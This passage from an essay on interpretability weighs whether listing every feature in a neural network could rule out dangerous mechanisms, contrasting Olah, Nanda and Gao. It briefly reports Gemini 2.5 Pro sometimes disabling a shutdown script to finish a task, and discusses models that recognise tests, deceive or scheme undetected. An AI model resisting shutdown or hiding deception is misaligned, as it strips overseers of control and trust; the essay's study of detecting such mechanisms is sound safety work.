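Other philosophers object that it is unclear how to determine which details are relevant to a contrast. They also argue that the account could still require ever finer detail, because each part of a mechanism has its own parts, which may also be relevant. In a neural network, the finest level of detail is the weights and the arithmetic, but an explanation at that level would be little more than a copy of the network.

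On another view, an explanation can be more informative when it leaves out details. The statement "The model declines whenever any of these three features is active" gives less detail about each case than an exact record of the activations, but it covers many more cases. This makes it more useful for predicting behaviour on new inputs.

### What different uses require

The researchers who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed to find only one direction that worked, not every internal sign that the model had recognised a test. Explaining a single behaviour can take even less. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they stated that shutdown took priority, the model always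 complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

Detecting a dangerous mechanism does not always require high recall. Suppose the mechanism involves ten features and a method finds each one with 50% probability, independently of the others. The method will find at least one feature 99.9% of the time, but all ten only 0.1% of the time. Researchers would almost certainly notice the mechanism, but they would probably miss part of it if they tried to remove it feature by feature.

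Ruling out a mechanism is harder, particularly if it depends on a single feature. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model contains such a feature. They then find nothing using a method that would detect it 90% of the time and never gives false positives. The chance that the feature exists falls to 1.1%. If the method would detect it only half the time, the chance falls to 5.3%.

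An incomplete search can therefore provide evidence that a dangerous feature is absent, but the strength of that evidence depends on the search's recall, which is the share of features of that kind that it finds. Nobody knows this share for a large model, and it may be far lower for rare features than for common ones.

### Listing every feature as a safety strategy

One reason to want a complete list of features is the hope of ruling out dangerous behaviour. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an essay on the long-term goals of Anthropic's interpretability research, Olah (2023) wants to support claims such as "a model will never lie". These claims concern the worst case on unfamiliar inputs, while machine learning researchers normally measure average performance. A complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", so they could examine features instead of trying every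 input.

Examining features is appealing because there are far fewer of them than there are combinations of them. A hundred features that are each on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations, but researchers would need to examine only the hundred features. This works only if they can judge each feature separately. A model might have one feature that encodes a secret and another that promotes pleasing the user. Each could be harmless alone, but the model might reveal the secret when both are active.

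Olah calls the idea of listing every feature in a model vague and highly speculative, and says it would require solving superposition and the problem of scale. Even a complete list might be too long for people to understand. One hope is that features form families, such as "this token in this language", which would make a long list easier to organise. Researchers could also use AI to examine the list, but they would need a reason to trust that AI.

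### Whether a network has a finite list of features

The strategy also assumes that everything important in a network appears as a feature. Critics of this assumption draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without explicitly representing it. A chess program may always move its knights correctly because many small procedures together produce legal moves, though no single part represents the rule.

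AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, may prefer a move because it scored best in a long search through possible continuations. The program represents its choice somewhere, but possibly not the reason for it. Similarly, animals behave in ways that tend to spread their genes without representing that aim. A language model could also deceive people without having a feature for deception, in which case researchers looking for one would not find it.

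Critics also doubt that a list of features has a natural end. "Dog" could be one feature, or each breed could have its own. A large enough sparse autoencoder could even give every item in its training data a separate entry in the list. Some features may also be hard to recognise. For example, a variable that counts the steps of an internal procedure would matter to the computation but might not correspond to anything in the input or output.

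These objections are weaker against lists of physical parts, such as weights and neurons, but nobody can judge whether a model is safe by examining such parts one at a time. Critics accept that networks represent many important things explicitly and that searching for features can reveal dangerous mechanisms, but they doubt that a list of features could guarantee that a model has no such mechanisms.

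### Partial or full understanding

Nanda and colleagues have given up complete reverse-engineering as a goal. Under what they call a pragmatic approach, they now choose tasks that give measurable evidence of progress on a safety problem. They argue that the field's successes so far came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding", and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. They still value sparse autoencoders for discovering unexpected things, but prefer to build a suitable dataset when they know what they are looking for.

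They do not rule out that more ambitious work could eventually succeed. But in a 2025 podcast quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust assurances that some people want.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who helped develop the models with sparse weights, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that knowing why a safety method works makes it easier to tell whether it will keep working on future models, which may be very different. Full understanding could also let researchers distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming.

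Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible and that nobody has a fully rigorous definition of it. Researchers have to use weaker tests because every existing method scores zero on the strictest ones they can devise. Gao sees this as room for measurable progress. Circuits in sparse models already pass a somewhat stricter test than the naming circuit did. For the sparse models, researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole range of training text, not just over similar prompts.

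A commenter on Gao's essay objects that even one perfectly reliable answer about a model requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates that answer. The commenter was once more hopeful that researchers could make a good case without a proof, but now thinks that self-repair and attention heads that oppose the right answer make this hard in practice. They still want ambitious research to continue, partly because its methods seem more likely to work on very different AI systems.
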